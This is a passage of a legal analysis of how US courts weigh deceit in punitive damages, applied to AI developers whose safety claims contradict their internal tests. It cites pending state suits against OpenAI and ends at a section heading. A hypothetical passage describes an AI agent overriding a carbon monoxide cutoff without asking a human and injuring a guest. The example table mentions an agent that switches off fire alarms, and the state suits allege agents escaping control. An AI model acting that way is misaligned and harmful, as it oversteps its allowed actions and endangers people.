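# When AI developers' safety claims contradict what they know: deceit as a factor in US punitive damages

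## What are punitive damages, and how do courts review them?

Punitive damages are money that a US court orders a wrongdoer to pay an injured person, on top of compensation, to punish the wrongdoer and deter others. When a defendant challenges the amount as too large, judges consider how blameworthy its conduct was, including whether the harm came from deceit or accident. That question now matters to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), which publish a lot about the safety of their systems. Two state attorneys general accuse one of these companies, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of assuring the public of safety while it knew of serious dangers. Judges developed the law that would govern a punitive award in such a dispute in earlier cases, mostly about cars, insurance and cigarettes.

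### Compensation and punishment

A jury that finds for the plaintiff in a civil case can award compensatory damages, which cover the plaintiff's loss, and punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. In *Cooper Industries, Inc. v. Leatherman Tool Group, Inc.* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court likened punitive damages to private fines. How much the plaintiff lost is essentially a question of fact, but punitive damages express the jury's moral condemnation, and the jury cannot calculate the amount from invoices or medical bills.

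In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court traced the modern doctrine of punitive damages to two English decisions of 1763 against government officers. In one of them, the jury awarded £300, although the judge thought £20 might have covered the injury. In most American states, the jury still sets the amount first, and the trial judge and then the appellate courts review it. Jurors get little guidance on how to choose the amount. In Alabama, for example, judges told them to consider the character and degree of the wrong and the need to prevent similar wrongs, but not how to turn those factors into a figure.

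Punitive awards vary widely relative to compensation. In one study of jury awards in state civil trials, which the Court discussed in *Exxon*, the median was 62 cents in punitive damages for every dollar of compensation. The mean was $2.90 and the standard deviation $13.81, so the typical award was modest but a few were very large. The data predate 2008, but they show why the justices called the "stark unpredictability" of punitive awards the real problem.

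### Whether state law allows punishment at all

State law determines whether a jury can punish a defendant at all, and the federal Constitution separately limits how large the punitive award can be. A plaintiff can therefore show that state law allows punitive damages and still lose most of the money because the award is unconstitutionally large.

States differ on when they allow punitive damages. As the Court summarized state law in *Exxon*, Nebraska bars them entirely, and Louisiana, Massachusetts, New Hampshire and Washington permit them only where a statute says so. Most other states reserve them for outrageous conduct, which can mean gross negligence or reckless indifference to other people's rights as well as deliberate wrongdoing.

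California, home to many of the leading AI companies, requires stronger proof. Under section 3294 of the California Civil Code, the plaintiff must show oppression, fraud or malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Any one of the three is enough, so a plaintiff can qualify for punitive damages without proving that anyone lied. The claim must also rest on something other than a breach of contract. To punish a corporation, the plaintiff must tie the wrongdoing to an officer, a director or a managing agent, meaning an employee with enough discretion over corporate policy. The state's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 3947. Punitive Damages*, as reproduced by Justia, sets out the same requirements for jurors.

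Some states also cap punitive damages by statute. At the time of *Exxon*, Virginia's cap was $350,000, and Ohio's was twice the compensatory damages in most tort cases (a tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract). Alaska generally allowed up to three times the compensatory damages or $500,000, whichever was greater, with a higher cap for a defendant that acted for financial gain and knew what the consequences would be. Under a rule like Alaska's, proof of what a company knew can raise the statutory cap before a court considers any constitutional limit.

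### Why the Constitution limits the sum

The constitutional limit comes from the Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states from taking a person's property without due process of law. In *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996), a case about a carmaker that sold a repainted car as new, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a punitive award as "grossly excessive" for the first time in decades. Its main reason was that people are entitled to fair notice of which conduct a state will punish and how severe the punishment may be. The Court was also concerned that a jury in one state could use a huge award to impose that state's policy on the whole country.

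Seven years later, in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), a suit by policyholders against their insurer, the U.S. Supreme Court added that punitive damages serve the same purposes as criminal penalties, but without the protections of a criminal trial. The Court said vague jury instructions make this problem worse, as does evidence of a company's net worth, which can lead jurors to use their verdict to express a dislike of big business.

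Justices Scalia, Thomas and Ginsburg dissented in *State Farm*. Scalia and Thomas maintained that the Constitution does not limit the size of punitive awards. The majority's rule has governed lower courts since then.

### The three guideposts

In *Gore* the Court gave reviewing judges three tests, which it called guideposts:

1. the reprehensibility of the defendant's conduct, that is, how blameworthy it was;
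2. the ratio of the punitive damages to the harm, or potential harm, that the plaintiff suffered;
3. the difference between the award and the civil penalties available in comparable cases.

Reprehensibility matters most. In *State Farm* the Court told judges to assess it by asking whether

- the harm was physical or economic;
- the defendant did not care about other people's health or safety, or recklessly ignored the danger to them;
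- the target of the conduct was financially vulnerable;
- the conduct involved repeated actions or was an isolated incident;
- the harm was the result of "intentional malice, trickery, or deceit, or mere accident".

A false assurance of safety bears most directly on the question about deceit (the deceit factor), though it may also help to show disregard for safety. One factor in the plaintiff's favor may be too little to sustain an award, and the absence of all five makes any award suspect. Judges also presume that compensation has already made the plaintiff whole, so the conduct has to be bad enough to call for something more. Even when a defendant is liable, a court can reject the amount of punitive damages. In BMW's case, the Supreme Court accepted that Alabama could punish the company for wrongly concealing the repainting, but it rejected a $2 million punishment.

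In *State Farm*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that juries may punish a company only for what it did to injure the plaintiff, and not because it is an "unsavory" business in general. The plaintiffs had presented evidence of the insurer's practices across the country over twenty years, most of it unrelated to claims like theirs. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), a suit by a smoker's widow, the Court held that jurors may consider harm to people outside the case as evidence that the conduct was especially reprehensible, but may not punish the defendant directly for that harm.

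On that reasoning, the user of an AI product could point out that a misleading assurance had put millions of others at risk, but could not collect punitive damages on their behalf. An internal warning about cyberattacks would probably add little to a suit over bad medical advice.

The ratio guidepost comes closest to setting a numerical limit on punitive damages. The Court in *State Farm* declined to fix a maximum but said that few awards well beyond a single-digit ratio will satisfy due process, so the usual ceiling is roughly nine times compensatory damages. It also cited an earlier remark that an award of more than four times compensatory damages might be close to the constitutional limit. A higher ratio may be acceptable where a particularly egregious act caused only a small economic loss, or where the injury is hard to detect. Where compensatory damages are already substantial, the Constitution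 may allow only an equal sum in punitive damages.

| Case | Compensatory damages | Punitive damages | Ratio | Result in the Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gore* | $4,000 | $2 million | 500 to 1 | Struck down as grossly excessive |
| *Cooper* | $50,000 | $4.5 million | 90 to 1 | Returned to the appeals court for a fresh review |
| *State Farm* | $1 million | $145 million | 145 to 1 | Struck down; a sum near $1 million was likely the limit |
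| *Williams* | about $821,000 | $79.5 million | about 97 to 1 | Returned to Oregon over punishment for harm to others; no ruling on size |

Because the test is a multiple of compensatory damages, the punitive award a court will uphold depends heavily on their size. Nine times a loss of $50,000 is $450,000, a very small sum for a large technology company. But the Court has said that a defendant's wealth cannot justify an otherwise unconstitutional award.

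Courts compare punitive damages with civil penalties because the penalties a legislature sets give companies fair notice of how seriously it treats an offense. In *Gore* the maximum fine under Alabama's deceptive practices law was $2,000, and in *State Farm* the most relevant penalty was a $10,000 fine for fraud. Both were far smaller than the jury's award. The comparison is harder when the number of violations is disputed. Oregon law in *Cooper* allowed up to $25,000 per violation, and the plaintiff wanted to count each of thousands of promotional items showing a doctored photograph, while the defendant counted a single violation. The Supreme Court did not decide the question, though it noted that one of the lower court's observations fitted the smaller count better. A safety claim on a website that millions of people read would raise the same problem on a far larger scale.

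### Review from the beginning

*Cooper* requires appellate judges to decide *de novo* whether an award is constitutional, which means they apply the guideposts themselves without deferring to the trial judge's conclusion. The justices reasoned that "gross excessiveness" has no precise meaning in the abstract and gains one only as appellate courts apply it in case after case.

Appellate courts defer more to a jury's findings of fact than to its decision about how much to punish. In *Gore* the Court accepted the jury's finding that BMW had suppressed a material fact, then decided for itself how blameworthy that was. If a jury found that an AI developer had lied about a safety test, the developer would have a hard time reopening that finding on appeal, but it could argue again about how much punishment the lie could justify.

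### Civil penalties are a different remedy

When a state sues, it often seeks civil penalties rather than punitive damages. The legislature sets the amount of a civil penalty, usually as a maximum for each violation, and the defendant pays it to the state. The penalty does not depend on what any one customer lost, and the guideposts were not designed to measure it. In a settlement described on the California Attorney General's *Consumer Protection* page (2026), Aspen Dental, accused of false advertising among other things, agreed to pay $2 million in penalties and a separate $300,000 in restitution.

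California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026. The title of his filing, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, does not list punitive damages. (Abatement is a court order to end a public nuisance.) Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he objects to, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that it takes the matter seriously and that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified.

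In Florida's suit of June 2026, the state's Attorney General is enforcing both its consumer-protection statute and the common law, the rules that judges have built up through decisions. According to PPC Land (2026), the counts include fraudulent misrepresentation, and the suit seeks civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and, separately, damages. Evidence of what OpenAI knew could support several of these claims, but a court would calculate the penalties and the damages by different rules.

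Penalties can still influence a private case through the third guidepost. Fortune (2026) reported that penalties under SB 53, California's AI safety law, could run into the millions of dollars, depending on a violation's severity and duration. The article covered a watchdog group's allegation that OpenAI had broken the law; the company says it complies. A developer facing a penalty that large would find it harder than BMW did to argue that it had no warning of a multimillion-dollar punishment.

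### What developers publish and what they keep

AI developers make most of their formal statements about safety in a few kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing its models and for responding when a model reaches a given level of danger. A system card is released with a particular model and reports that model's safety tests and known risks. Voluntary commitments are public promises about testing or security that no statute required. Developers also discuss safety in blog posts, advertisements and interviews, usually less carefully.

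Outsiders seldom see a company's full test results, incident logs and warnings from staff. The state suits give an idea of what such records might contain. California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) more than 80 times during testing. Florida's attorney general says the company suppressed internal safety warnings (Fortune, 2026). Both are allegations, and OpenAI holds most of the documents needed to test them. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. According to Boone, OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with Bonta's office and has published detailed technical and independent reports.

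## How heavily does deceit weigh, and must it have caused the harm?

The Supreme Court has never said that deceit outweighs every other factor in deciding a company's punishment, even when internal records contradict the company's public assurances. It has treated physical danger as more serious than financial loss, and it struck down large awards against two companies that had misled their customers. A plaintiff also has to connect the deceit with the injury, which is difficult for someone who never heard the false statement.

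### The order in *Gore*

In *Gore*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that some wrongs are more blameworthy than others, with violent crimes more serious than nonviolent ones and "trickery and deceit" worse than negligence. The Court added that omitting a material fact may be less blameworthy than deliberately making a false statement, particularly if the defendant had good reason to think it could stay silent.

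Lower courts have turned these remarks into a ranking. Dunham (2003), in *Applying Constitutional Limits on Punitive Damages to Franchise Disputes*, describes a "hierarchy of reprehensibility" drawn from a 2001 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California. Violence and threats of bodily harm rank first, and reckless disregard for health and safety ranks second. Affirmative acts of trickery and deceit rank third, above omissions and mere negligence. In 1996, the Second Circuit, which covers New York, had taken three aggravating factors from *Gore* (violence, deceit or malice, and repetition) without setting out a full scale.

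The four-step ranking goes slightly further than *Gore*. The Court compared deceit with negligence but not with recklessness about safety, and *State Farm* assigns no weights to its five questions. Still, the ranking fits what the Court said about financial harm. In *Gore* it accepted that a defendant who causes financial loss can deserve a substantial penalty, especially if it acted intentionally through affirmative misconduct or targeted someone financially vulnerable. But it did not consider every act that causes financial loss serious enough for such a penalty. Deceit therefore makes a financial wrong worse, but not equivalent to endangering lives.

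A lie about safety can be both deceit and disregard for life. A carmaker that lies about a paint job has only deceived its customer, but one that lies about the brakes has also shown disregard for the customer's life, which the Ninth Circuit ranks as more serious. A developer that hid a dangerous fault in an AI system would likewise have done both.

### Why BMW's silence fell short

In January 1990, Dr. Ira Gore paid $40,750.88 for a new black BMW sedan in Birmingham, Alabama. About nine months later, a detailer noticed that the car had been repainted. BMW had repainted the roof, hood, trunk and quarter panels for $601.37. Gore and BMW both presumed that acid rain had damaged the finish on the way from Germany. BMW had told neither the dealer nor Gore about the work. Under a nationwide policy dating from 1983, it sold a repaired car as new, without disclosing the repair, if the work cost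 no more than 3 percent of the suggested retail price.

The jury awarded Gore $4,000 in compensatory damages, based on a former dealer's testimony that repainting took about 10 percent off a car's value. Gore also showed that BMW had sold 983 repainted cars with repairs costing more than $300, 14 of them in Alabama. He argued that $4,000 for each of roughly a thousand cars was a fitting penalty, and the jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages. The Alabama Supreme Court cut this to $2 million because the jurors had counted sales in other states.

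Alabama law treats the suppression of a material fact as fraud if the seller had a duty to disclose it, and the jury found that BMW's fraud was "gross, oppressive or malicious". Even so, the U.S. Supreme Court found none of the circumstances that make conduct particularly reprehensible, including deliberate false statements, affirmative misconduct, and the concealment of evidence of an improper motive. The Court had seen such conduct in two earlier cases, *Haslip* (1991) and *TXO* (1993), and had upheld the punitive damages in both. The award in *TXO* was $10 million, against a company that had schemed to reduce or eliminate the royalties it owed.

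BMW's managers explained their silence by pointing to the many state laws on when a carmaker must disclose repairs. The strictest laws the company cited set the threshold at 3 percent, the same as BMW's. The Court thought an executive could reasonably read such laws as safe harbors. There was no evidence that BMW had chosen its threshold in bad faith or had persisted after a court ruled against it. Five days after the verdict, it began disclosing all repairs nationwide. Justice Breyer observed in a separate opinion that Alabama's statute defined fraud and similar terms so broadly that they covered conduct much less egregious than the words suggest. Another Alabama jury, in a suit over the same policy, had awarded a similar amount in compensation but no punitive damages.

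A finding of fraud under state law therefore does not settle how a reviewing court will answer the constitutional question about deceit. An AI developer that left a troubling test result out of a system card could compare itself to BMW if no law required it to publish the result. The comparison would be much weaker if the result concerned a danger to users, because repainting Gore's car did not affect how it drove or its safety features. The comparison would fail if the developer falsely stated in the card that the model had passed the test.

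### False assurances in *State Farm*

The insurer in *State Farm* had done several of the things that BMW had not. In 1981 Curtis Campbell, driving in Utah with his wife, Inez, pulled out to pass six vans on a two-lane highway. An oncoming driver, Todd Ospital, swerved to avoid him and hit another vehicle. The crash killed Ospital and permanently disabled the other driver, Robert Slusher. Investigators and witnesses soon agreed that Campbell had caused it.

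Slusher and Ospital's estate offered to settle for $50,000, the limit of Campbell's policy. State Farm refused, ignored the advice of one of its investigators, and took the case to trial. It told the Campbells that their assets were safe, that they were not liable for the accident and that they did not need their own lawyer. The jury found Campbell entirely at fault, and the judgment came to $185,849. State Farm at first refused to pay the $135,849 above the policy limit, and its lawyer suggested that the Campbells put for-sale signs on their property. The trial court found that State Farm employees had altered company records to make Campbell look less culpable.

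When the Campbells sued State Farm for fraud and bad faith, the company called its decision to go to trial an honest mistake. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the Utah courts that State Farm deserved some punishment, but thought punitive damages near the $1 million in compensation were likely enough. It left the exact amount to the Utah courts.

This is the closest the Court has come to a case about a company that reassured people against its own staff's advice. The figure is surprisingly low, but deceit may not be the reason. The justices did not take the five questions one by one or say how much the false assurances counted. They gave other reasons for restraint. The harm was financial and emotional rather than physical, and State Farm had paid the whole judgment before the Campbells sued. The $1 million fully compensated them for eighteen months of distress, and it probably already included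 some of the outrage that punitive damages are supposed to express.

Few of those reasons would apply to a false assurance that led to someone's death. Dunham concluded only that even plainly egregious business conduct is unlikely to persuade the Court to accept a huge award, at least where nobody suffered a personal injury. That seems right, so proof of deceit does not by itself entitle a plaintiff to a high multiple.

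### What appeals courts count as deceit

The Supreme Court's wording groups malice, trickery and deceit together and contrasts them with accident, but many wrongs are neither lies nor accidents. Someone who deliberately copies a song, for example, has not necessarily deceived anybody. If a court asks only whether the defendant acted on purpose, the answer will be yes in almost every case about an intentional tort (a wrong that requires intent).

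The Third Circuit, which hears appeals from Pennsylvania, reads the factor this broadly. Sunrise, a company that managed two nursing homes, helped a new contractor recruit therapists away from CGB, a small business run from its owner's home. A Sunrise administrator told the therapists that CGB had lost its contracts because it could not comply with changes to Medicare, although CGB's owner had repeatedly told her that it could. Judge Jordan (2007), in *CGB Occupational v. RHA Health Ser Inc*, called the fifth question the "intent" subfactor and counted it against Sunrise. He relied on the false statements and on the administrator's decision to meet the therapists after two express warnings not to.

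Interfering with someone's contracts is an intentional tort, so intent counted once toward Sunrise's liability and again toward its punishment. The judges did check whether two of the reprehensibility questions, intent and repetition, overlapped. They decided that repetition added something because the administrator had carried on after a lawyer's letter suggested that her actions might be unlawful. They still thought the $2 million left by the trial judge was too much for an economic wrong that put nobody's health at risk, and they reduced it to $750,000.

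In August 2026 the same court found the factor present in a case that did not depend on deceit. A supervisor had subjected the only Black employee in his office to racial slurs, and managers had failed to discipline him. In *Holmes v. American HomePatient, Inc*, Judge McKee (2026) wrote for the court that the malice was a strong indicator of reprehensibility and that all five questions favored the employee. He gave less weight to the question about health and safety because it overlapped almost completely with the physical harm he had already counted. The court allowed punitive damages of four times the compensatory damages, though one of the three judges would have allowed only two times. The decision is not binding precedent.

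Courts have disagreed about what to do when intent is the only factor present. In a Sixth Circuit case over an unlicensed sample of an Ohio Players song on a Notorious B.I.G. album, the record company Westbound had won $366,939 in compensation and $3.5 million in punitive damages, according to the opinion posted by GW Law. As Loeb & Loeb's *Bridgeport Music Inc et al v Justin Combs* (2007) reports, the judges held that where a plaintiff proves only willfulness, due process allows a ratio of punitive to compensatory damages between 1 to 1 and 2 to 1.

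A California appeals court took a harsher view of a defendant who knew his conduct was illegal. It agreed with him that most of the factors were absent, but called the reprehensibility "severe" because the harm came from intentional malice. The law firm Horvitz & Levy questioned this reasoning, pointing out that California never allows punitive damages for a mere accident. If intent alone made conduct severe, nearly every punitive award in the state would qualify.

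The firm's objection is good, and *Gore* supports it. The jury in *Gore* found gross, oppressive or malicious fraud, but the Supreme Court still saw no aggravating factor. A court could answer the objection by reserving the factor for something worse than the intent that liability already requires, such as a deliberate lie or altered records.

A defendant can also face large punitive damages without having lied deliberately. A jury found that the testing company Intertek had committed negligent misrepresentation, which means making a false statement carelessly, and awarded $5 million in punitive damages on top of $1,045,000 in compensation (Judge Hardiman, 2015, *Brand Marketing Group LLC v. Intertek Testing Services NA, et al*). The Third Circuit upheld the award after finding that most of the five questions favored the plaintiff, according to *Punitive Damages Upheld in Commercial Litigation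 Case*.

| Case | Factors the court found | Compensatory damages | Jury's punitive award | Punitive award the court allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bridgeport* | Willfulness only | $366,939 | $3.5 million | Between 1 to 1 and 2 to 1 |
| *CGB* | Intent, financial vulnerability, repetition | $109,000 | $30 million | $750,000 (about 7 to 1) |
| *Brand Marketing* | Most of the five | $1,045,000 | $5 million | $5 million (about 5 to 1) |
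| *Holmes* | All five | $500,000 | $20 million | $2 million (4 to 1) |

The multiples do not rise consistently with the number of factors. CGB received a higher multiple than Holmes even though fewer factors favored it, perhaps because its compensation was much smaller. Fraud over property also does not always lead to a small award. Justice Nakayama (2015), writing for the Hawaii Supreme Court, upheld the full $1,642,857.13 punitive award against a man who had received property in a fraudulent transfer, part of a conspiracy to keep a couple from collecting a judgment.

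These decisions suggest that proof of deceit may count most toward punitive damages when the plaintiff is not suing for fraud. A fraud plaintiff has to prove deceit just to win, so a skeptical court may give it little further weight. But deceit is not required to win a suit over negligence or a defective product, so evidence that the developer knew its safety claims were false gives the court new information about how blameworthy the developer was.

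### Harm that results from the deceit

Under the Court's wording in *State Farm*, the harm must be "the result of" malice, trickery or deceit, so a lie that made no difference to what happened does not fit. The California jury instruction is looser. In the version reproduced in California Business Lawyer & Corporate Lawyer's *California Jury Instruction CACI 3947 Punitive Damages*, jurors may consider whether the defendant "acted with trickery or deceit", and that sentence does not require the deceit to have caused the harm. So a California jury could give weight to a lie that an appeals court would later disregard.

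The Supreme Court applies a related rule to evidence about what a company did elsewhere. The Campbells defended their evidence of State Farm's nationwide practices as proof of the company's motive. The Court accepted that lawful conduct in another state can help show that a defendant acted deliberately. But the conduct must have a nexus, or connection, to the specific harm the plaintiff suffered, and the judge must tell jurors not to punish conduct that was lawful where it occurred. The limit matters because state laws differ. In *Gore*, about 60 percent of the repainted cars had gone to states where BMW's silence was not an unfair trade practice.

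Much of the Campbells' evidence failed this test. The Utah Supreme Court had criticized State Farm for investigating an employee's personal life, which had nothing to do with how it handled the claims against Curtis Campbell. The Utah court had also relied on the company's failure to tell its headquarters about an earlier $100 million punitive award in Texas. In the Texas suit, a policyholder sued over their own claim, whereas the Campbells' dispute arose from claims that other people had made against them. The US Supreme Court thought the failure to report the award deserved little or no weight, though it said that other acts need not be identical to be relevant.

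An AI developer would find it hard to use the nexus rule against evidence about the safety claim itself. It publishes one system card for the whole country, so the same statement reached the plaintiff and everyone else. The developer would have more grounds to object if the plaintiff relied on tests of an earlier model. If that model had failed in the same way as the one that caused the harm, the results would help to show that the developer knew of the danger. Results about an unrelated fault would be more like the evidence from Texas.

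### Other people who heard the same lie

In *Philip Morris v. Williams*, the jury found that smoking killed Jesse Williams, that he smoked in large part because he thought it was safe, and that Philip Morris had knowingly and falsely led him to think so. The constitutional dispute was about harm to other smokers. His widow's lawyer had asked the jurors to think about how many other Jesse Williamses there had been in Oregon over forty years. Philip Morris asked the judge to tell the jurors not to punish it for harming people who could bring their own lawsuits, and the judge refused.

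The U.S. Supreme Court sided with Philip Morris by five votes to four. It held that jurors may treat harm to people outside the case as evidence of how reprehensible the company's conduct was, but may not punish the company for that harm. One reason, which bears directly on deceit, was that a company cannot defend itself against people who are not in court, for example by showing that some of them knew smoking was dangerous or had not relied on its statements. Jurors would also have to guess how many victims there were and how badly each had suffered. When the evidence or the lawyers' arguments create a real risk that jurors will confuse weighing harm to others with punishing for it, the judge must guard against that if a party asks.

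Justice Stevens, dissenting, wrote that "this nuance eludes me". In his view, a jury that raises an award because the defendant also hurt other people is punishing the defendant for hurting them. He compared the company to a murderer who deserves a heavier sentence because his bomb also injured dozens of bystanders. Justice Ginsburg could not see how jurors were supposed to use the harm to others under the instruction Philip Morris had proposed. The objection has some force, since both uses can lead to the same larger award. They differ mainly in what a lawyer may ask for. The widow's lawyer could use the other smokers to show how dangerous the deceit was, but could not ask for a sum on behalf of each of them.

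The majority did not decide whether the award was too large. According to Fortune's *Punitive damages ruling narrow confusing victory for business* (2007), all four dissenters were comfortable with its size because the company's deceit about the hazards of smoking was so egregious. That may be true of Stevens, who would have affirmed the award for essentially the reasons the Oregon court gave. It does not fit Justice Thomas, who rejects any constitutional limit on the size of punitive damages, so his vote is not evidence of how much deceit should weigh.

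### A bystander who never read the claims

None of these Supreme Court cases involved a company that deceived one person and injured another. AI agents could easily produce such a case. Suppose a developer states in a system card that its agent always asks a human before overriding a safety device, although the developer's own tests showed that the agent often does not. A property manager reads the card and puts the agent in charge of the boilers in an apartment building. One cold night the agent bypasses a carbon monoxide cutoff to keep the heat on, and the gas injures a tenant's guest, who has never heard of the system card. She sues the developer for negligence and wins $2 million in compensation, and state law allows the jury to add punitive damages.

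Her injury is physical, and the test results are strong evidence that the developer disregarded other people's safety. The open question is whether the false statement counts as well. (The people whom a Tesla struck in the *Benavides* case, discussed later, were bystanders too.)

The argument for counting the developer's lie to the manager starts with the Court's wording, which concerns how the harm came about and does not specify whom the defendant must have misled. If the manager would not have installed the agent without the assurance, the guest's injury resulted from the deceit in the ordinary sense. Jordan's opinion in *CGB* supports the guest. Sunrise's administrator lied to the therapists, not to CGB, whose owner knew the truth. The Third Circuit still counted the lies because they made the therapists more willing to leave and so led to CGB's loss. It would also seem unfair for the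 lie to matter less in the guest's case than in the manager's, since he could have asked questions or bought another product and she had no choice.

The developer would answer that a court may punish it only for the conduct that harmed the plaintiff. It would argue that poor design and testing injured the guest, while the false statement wronged the manager, who can bring his own suit. It would also cite *Williams*, where the majority treated a person's failure to rely on the company's statements as a possible defense. But that passage was about smokers who were not parties to the lawsuit, and whose own claims might have depended on being deceived. The guest is a party to this one, and she can win her negligence claim without having believed anything the developer said.

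Repeated punishment is a more serious worry, because every customer who read the card might seek punitive damages for the same false statement. California law partly addresses this, since courts there consider punitive damages already imposed for the same conduct when deciding how much more is needed (Justia, *CACI No. 3940. Punitive Damages*). The developer could also object to double counting, because the same test results prove both the lie and the disregard for safety. McKee's treatment of overlapping factors in *Holmes* suggests that a court might then give the second factor less weight.

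Much would depend on the manager's testimony. If he relied on the assurance, the lie contributed to the guest's injury and she has the stronger argument, although *CGB* concerned business losses and binds only the courts of one circuit. If he never opened the system card, or would have bought the agent anyway, the lie played no part in her injury and should not count as deceit. She could still use the test results to show disregard for safety, because that depends on what the developer knew and did, regardless of what anyone else believed.

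With $2 million in compensation, the limit in *Bridgeport* would be $4 million in punitive damages if the guest could prove only intent. Physical injury and disregard for safety could justify more, and the 4 to 1 ratio in *Holmes* would give her $8 million. A cautious court might instead consider $2 million in compensation substantial and allow only another $2 million in punitive damages. Proof that the developer also lied to the manager could raise the award within that range or beyond it, but none of these courts has assigned a separate amount to deceit.

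## How do courts tell a lie from recklessness and from optimism?

In the boiler example, the developer's own tests contradicted its system card. Most developers accused of deceit would have a better defense. They might say that they believed what they published, that they were only giving an opinion, or that no sensible customer would have taken the words literally. Courts assess these defenses by asking what the speaker knew and how definite the statement was. Fraud requires scienter, which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true.

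| Category | Legal test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing falsehood | The speaker knows the statement is false | A developer writes that outside experts tested its model, knowing that none did |
| Indifference to truth | The speaker does not believe the statement, or does not care whether it is true | A marketing manager writes that the model never suggests drug doses, without asking anyone |
| Conscious disregard of danger | The defendant knows of a serious danger and deliberately fails to avoid it | Managers read that an agent switches off fire alarms, and release it unchanged |
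| Negligence | The speaker believes the statement but has no reasonable grounds for it | Staff report a clean result without noticing that they tested the wrong version |
| Honest but mistaken opinion | The speaker sincerely holds the view and has the basis a listener would expect | Evaluators run thorough tests, conclude that misuse is unlikely, and turn out to be wrong |
| Puffery | The claim is too vague or boastful for a reasonable person to rely on | An advertisement promises "intelligence you can count on" |

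### Not knowing and not caring

American fraud law shares its basic test with *Derry v Peek* (1889), an English case decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. The directors of a Plymouth tramway company stated in a prospectus that an Act of Parliament gave the company the right to use steam power. In fact the Act allowed steam only if the Board of Trade, a government department, consented. The Board refused for most of the line, the company failed, and Sir Henry Peek, a shareholder, sued the directors for deceit.

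In *Derry v Peek*, the trial judge found that a company's directors had honestly believed its prospectus. The Court of Appeal held them liable anyway because they had no reasonable grounds for the belief, but the House of Lords reversed that decision. Lord Herschell wrote that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker makes it knowingly, without belief in its truth, or "recklessly, careless whether it be true or false". "Careless" here means indifferent to whether the statement is true. As the directors' lawyers explained, a mistake made through carelessness is not fraud.

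An unreasonable belief can still help to prove fraud, because the weaker its grounds, the more easily a jury can conclude that the speaker never held it. Lord Bramwell thought the fraud charge against the directors wholly unfounded, but he worried that the public was at the mercy of company promoters, who were "sometimes dishonest, sometimes over sanguine".

Section 526 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American common law, deals with scienter. A Varsity Tutors study guide paraphrases it as covering both a speaker who knows that the facts are not as stated and one who lacks confidence in the statement's accuracy. An AI developer that privately considers a test unreliable but publishes the result as settled could therefore commit fraud without knowing that the result was wrong.

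### Recklessness about danger

Lawyers also use "recklessness" to mean disregard of danger, which doesn't require a false statement. A developer that publishes a frank warning and then releases a dangerous model has not deceived its readers, but it may have consciously disregarded their safety. Another developer might deceive readers without endangering anyone, for example by inventing a score on a chess test. A plaintiff may therefore be able to prove one of these *State Farm* factors, deceit or reckless disregard of safety, without the other.

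Under the California jury instruction reproduced by Justia, people act with knowing disregard when they are aware of the probable dangerous consequences of an act and deliberately fail to avoid them. Negligence requires no such awareness. California also has a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 1903. Negligent Misrepresentation*, describes as a form of deceit even though the speaker honestly believed the statement. A developer can therefore owe compensation for this form of deceit without having lied.

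### Boasts and opinions

A developer can argue that a claim was puffery, a boast too general to check. Varsity Tutors contrasts a seller who calls a car the best on the lot with one who says it has never been in an accident, which a buyer can verify. According to the consultancy Keystone, courts may also treat "AI-driven" or "AI-enabled" as generalized optimism.

Opinions are harder to judge, because they can be specific and still uncertain. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, told investors before selling shares that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued as well.

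Justice Kagan, writing for the Court, compared "the coffee is hot" with "I think the coffee is hot". If the coffee is cold but the speaker thought it was hot, only the first sentence is false. A sincere opinion that turns out to be wrong is not a false statement of fact.

A stated opinion is a false statement if the speaker does not hold it, at least when the opinion also proves wrong. An opinion can also contain a false factual claim. If a developer says "we think the model is safe because outside experts examined it" and no experts did, it has made a false statement even if it sincerely believes the model is safe.

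Even a sincere opinion can be misleading if it omits known facts. Investors may reasonably assume that a company made a proper inquiry before giving its opinion, and that the opinion fairly matches what the company knew. Kagan gave the example of a company that says its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice.

A company need not mention every doubt, though. If six senior attorneys approve a practice and one junior attorney objects, the company can call the practice lawful without reporting the objection, even if the junior attorney proves right. Whether an omission misleads also depends on context, including any warnings in the document and the customs of the industry. A precise opinion suggests more research than a vague one. A reader would expect "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" to rest on a more careful count than "enough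 supply". The funds alleged that one of Omnicare's attorneys had warned of a "heightened risk" in a particular contract. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether the funds had alleged an omission that made the opinion misleading.

One evaluator's unease about a model would resemble the junior attorney's objection. But if evaluators can reliably repeat a dangerous failure in testing, six colleagues' good impressions of the model do not outweigh it. A developer that still called the risk low would need a reason, such as a safeguard it had added since the test.

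*Omnicare* was decided under section 11 of the Securities Act, which makes companies liable for misleading registration statements whatever their intent. A plaintiff suing for deceit must also prove scienter, so the case does not settle when an omission is fraud. But the Court drew its account of opinions partly from the common law, including section 539 of the Restatement. Under that section, an opinion can imply that the speaker knows of nothing incompatible with it, particularly when the speaker has special knowledge that the listener lacks, as a developer with unpublished test results does.

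### Half-truths and silence

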